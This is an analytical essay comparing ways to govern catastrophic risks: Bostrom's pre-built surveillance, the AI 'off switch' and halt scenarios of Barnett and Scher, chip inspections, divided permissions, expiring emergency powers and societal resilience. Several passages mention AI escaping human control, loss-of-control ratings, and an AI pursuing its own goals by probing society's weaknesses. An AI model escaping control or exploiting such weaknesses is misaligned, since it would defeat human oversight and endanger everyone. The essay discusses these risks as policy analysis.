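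Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a reliable surveillance system after a black ball appears. The system would take years to build, whereas somebody might publish a recipe for mass destruction within days of a scientific discovery. Governments might also fail to agree even when the danger is clear, as decades of limited nuclear disarmament show. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it largely unused.

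### Abuse and error

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never intended to use it that way. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and majorities could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might end political progress permanently. Bostrom does not say whether the protection would be worth these dangers. He offers one reason for stronger powers, and its weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

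Two historical cases suggest how such power might be abused. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an unusually thorough population register for ordinary administrative purposes, and it recorded people's religion. After invading in 1940, the Germans used the register to find Jews, and they murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population, a much larger share than in France or Belgium. Historians cite the register as one of several reasons for the difference. A country's own government can also abuse its power. In 1963 the FBI began tapping Martin Luther King's telephones with the attorney general's approval, and the following year it sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge suicide.

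Even honest officials would make many mistakes. Suppose the world has 8,000 would-be attackers, and the system identifies 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent person in 1,000. It would still miss 80 attackers and flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people per plotter after losing a few great cities, but this ratio would be ten times higher. If a single missed attacker could destroy civilisation, even a 90 per cent chance of identifying all 8,000 would require the chance of missing each one to be below one in 76,000. Heavy surveillance might also anger people enough to create new attackers.

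A world government offers no sure protection against a Type-0 disaster, which by definition is one that even well-coordinated people would cause by accident. More power might even increase some of the dangers. Bostrom notes that leaders with strong surveillance powers might become more prone to foolish decisions, and that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

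Bostrom's best reply is that if careful people begin a surveillance project in a calm period, they might prevent a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis. This is plausible if a crisis is likely anyway. But he concedes that even a well-run system could inspire imitations that lack its democratic safeguards.

In practice he recommends starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of equipment. Sales of DNA-making machines could be restricted, with a few monitored companies making DNA to order. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological and nuclear weapons, suggests that limited measures can achieve a lot. The cult released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. By the second attack, police had found chemical traces near the cult's compound and were two days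 away from a planned raid. Quicker ordinary policing might have prevented the subway attack without mass surveillance.

### The same bind in AI policy

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) considered a similar choice over AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far more capable than people to escape human control by default and probably cause extinction. They compared four ways governments might respond and rated the dangers of each.

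| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the American government races to build superhuman AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies lead, with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
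| Threat of Sabotage: rival states slow each other down by threatening to attack AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher prefer the first scenario, mainly because they think learning to control superhuman AI could take decades and a race would leave no time to notice mistakes. They recognise that most governments don't yet want a halt. For now, they ask for the off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that would make a worldwide halt possible. Governments that disagree about extinction might still want the off switch as a defence against terrorists or stolen AI systems.

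The bind is clearest in their list of ways the US National Project could fail. Under governance failure, they include an authoritarian power grab using AI, a government that has superhuman AI but doesn't use it because it fears abuses of power, and a government that finds the measures needed for safety too invasive to be politically possible. A check that makes the power grab harder can make the other two failures more likely. For example, a president who needs a court's approval to shut down a foreign AI project is less able to become a dictator but may also act too late.

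The off switch resembles Bostrom's unused surveillance system, except that it would mainly monitor computer chips instead of people. That makes it much less intrusive, though still open to abuse. Barnett and Scher write that central control of computing power "poses a major risk of authoritarian control" during a long halt. They propose reducing the risk through a treaty that imposes the same duties on every member and that members enforce together.

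The ratings are their own judgements. The off switch has the same lock-in rating as two of the alternatives, so its advantage comes from the other three columns. A reader who thinks developers will learn to control AI fairly easily has less reason to choose the off switch, especially since a halt would also delay cures and other benefits.

### A break-even calculation

Invented figures can illustrate what the choice depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a strong new institution and 4 per cent with one. Suppose also that, if the world avoids catastrophe, the institution has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The overall chance of tyranny is then 0.96 × 0.05, or 4.8 per cent.

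Let C be the loss from the catastrophe and T the loss from the tyranny. The institution lowers the expected loss if

0.04C + 0.048T < 0.10C

which means that T must be less than 1.25C. The institution is worth having only if the tyranny would be less than 1.25 times as bad as the catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny is 10 per cent instead of 5, the figure falls to 0.625.

More generally, let p be the chance of catastrophe without the institution, q the chance with it, and r the chance of tyranny if the world avoids catastrophe. The condition is

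T/C < (p − q) / ((1 − q) × r)

The next table keeps p at 10 per cent and shows how many times as bad as the catastrophe the tyranny would have to be for the institution to do more harm than good.

| Chance of catastrophe with the institution | 1 per cent chance of tyranny | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 8.2 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| 4 per cent | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 8 per cent | 2.2 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

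Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should accept the institution in five of the nine cases and reject it in four. If all nine cases are treated as equally likely, the break-even figure is 1.05, so close to 1 that a slight change in any estimate could reverse the answer. The table also covers only a modest range of estimates. Caplan's estimates of the chance of a lasting world tyranny ran from 0.1 to 25 per cent, depending on how many countries remain. With q at 4 per cent, using those two figures for r gives break-even points of 62.5 and 0.25.

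The calculation also assumes that tyranny can't arise without the institution. If there were a 2 per cent chance of tyranny anyway, the break-even figure in the first example would rise from 1.25 to 2, because the institution would add less danger. This puts numbers on Bostrom's argument about building surveillance in calm times.

How T compares with C depends on the catastrophe. If it is extinction, many people would consider even a permanent tyranny less bad, as long as most lives under it were worth living. If the catastrophe kills 15 per cent of humanity and the survivors recover, a permanent tyranny is probably many times worse. If it is ten times worse, the institution in the first example would need a chance of tyranny below about 0.6 per cent. Bostrom set his threshold below extinction because he thought even people suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent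 regional destruction. That seems right for powers that people could later withdraw, but a lower threshold weakens the case for powers they might never be able to take back.

### Governing a connected world

In *A Safe Governance Space for Humanity* (2022), Len Fisher and Anders Sandberg treated global catastrophic risks as networks whose parts keep adapting to one another, in a world also made of such networks. A small change in one part can spread and grow, and the whole system can shift abruptly with little or no warning. Fisher and Sandberg asked what conditions governance must meet to work in such a system. Institutions would have to consider connected risks together, look for small changes early, and revise their own rules as the system changed.

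The 2008 rice crisis shows why coordination between governments could matter and why it need not require much power. The world price roughly tripled within months, although the harvest had not failed. India and Vietnam restricted exports to protect their own consumers, and alarmed importers then bought extra rice. The price began to fall after Japan signalled that it might release rice from storage. The G20 later set up a system for sharing information on crops and stocks, which can warn governments about a shortage without giving anyone authority over farmers.

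This approach suits dangers that spread through food, finance or disease, where people mostly want to avoid the disaster and lack information about each other. It would do much less against a determined attacker with an easily made weapon. Fisher and Sandberg's conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a government could meet them and still fail because it lacked money or a rival refused to cooperate.

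### Narrow treaties with inspectors

A treaty can limit inspectors' authority to one kind of weapon or machine. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. They needed access to chemical plants and storage sites, but not to private correspondence.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is weak at detecting weapons that members don't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another member's suspicious sites, but none ever has, perhaps because each fears a demand in return.

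Barnett and Scher think that AI chips are a promising target for similar inspections. Training advanced AI takes large numbers of them, they are hard to hide and easy to count, and few companies can make them. The main difficulty, they say, is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If a project needed 100,000 chips today and that number fell by two-thirds each year, it would need about 400 in five years. Inspectors who began with giant data centres would eventually have to search ordinary offices, so a narrow treaty would come to require broad surveillance.

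Inspections therefore work best against dangers that depend on something rare, bulky or slow to make, such as missiles, enriched uranium and, for now, the largest AI systems. They can restrain states in a Type-2a rivalry, which domestic policing can't. They offer little protection against a small group that can make a weapon in a kitchen, or against a state that is willing to break the treaty and powerful enough to bear the consequences.

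### Dividing power and limiting its duration

Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system that works only if several independent bodies give permission, and that shows officials only the information they need. The number of permissions required matters a great deal. Suppose there are five bodies, a would-be tyrant has a 10 per cent chance of controlling each one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing permission in a real emergency.

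| Bodies that must agree | Chance that the tyrant can switch the system on | Chance that it stays off in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 per cent | practically zero |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 per cent | 23 per cent |

Requiring three of the five keeps both errors below 1 per cent, so the dilemma Barnett and Scher describe is less severe than it first appears. But this works only if the bodies are independent in practice. A ruling party that appoints all five could control them all, and a frightening attack could lead them all to make the same mistake. Ostrom's villagers had a stake in checking on one another, which officials who share an employer may lack.

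Bostrom also mentions sending suspicious footage, with identities hidden, to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities if at least ten of them ask for an investigation. If each citizen wrongly asked for an investigation 5 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of harmless footage would reach the authorities. At a 10 per cent error rate, more than half of it would. The strength of such a safeguard may thus depend on an error rate that nobody can know until the system is running.

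Expiry dates are an older safeguard, with a mixed record. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then he had banned every other party, and a parliament containing only his supporters renewed the act. In the United States, a 1976 law made national emergencies lapse each year unless the president renewed them. Presidents have kept the emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in 2019.

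The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger version in 2004. Emergency powers would lapse every two months unless the legislature renewed them, and each renewal would need a larger majority, rising from just over half to 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. Just over a fifth of legislators could then end a prolonged emergency by voting against renewal. South Africa's constitution has a milder form of this rule, requiring a 60 per cent majority for every extension after the first.

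Such limits suit temporary dangers, like an epidemic or a wave of attacks, better than Bostrom's worst cases. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb and no defence existed, the emergency would never end, and a fifth of the legislature could leave the world unprotected by blocking renewal. Expiry dates also restrict the legal use of a tool without removing it. If a government lets a surveillance law lapse but keeps the cameras and databases, much of the danger remains, so the law should require it to dismantle them too.

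### Resilience

Another option is to accept that dangerous technology will spread and to make society better able to withstand it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want a broad set of defences centred on resilience.

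They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, so the idea now has wealthy supporters, though the commitment does not yet provide protection. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core of America's critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. An electricity company that kept manual controls and staff who could use them would be safer against cyberattacks, software faults and misbehaving AI.

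That breadth is the main attraction, since nobody has to predict the exact hazard. Resilience also gives rulers little extra power. Food reserves and clean indoor air can't be used to identify dissidents, and leaders have fewer excuses for emergency rule when society copes well with shocks.

The limits of defensive technology depend on how much stronger attack is than defence. Suppose better ventilation, masks and quick testing cut the spread of a disease by 70 per cent. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. If each would otherwise infect twelve, as with measles, the average is still 3.6 and the outbreak keeps growing. An engineered virus might spread more like measles. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

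Kapoor et al. and Bostrom both take seriously a world in which powerful technology is widely available, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much time and warning society will have. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the earlier essay behind the resilience approach, likens AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but spread through organisations that had time to adjust. If AI follows that pattern, people can repair weaknesses as they find them. A sudden pandemic that killed most people would leave no time for repairs, and an AI pursuing its own goals could look for whichever weaknesses remained.
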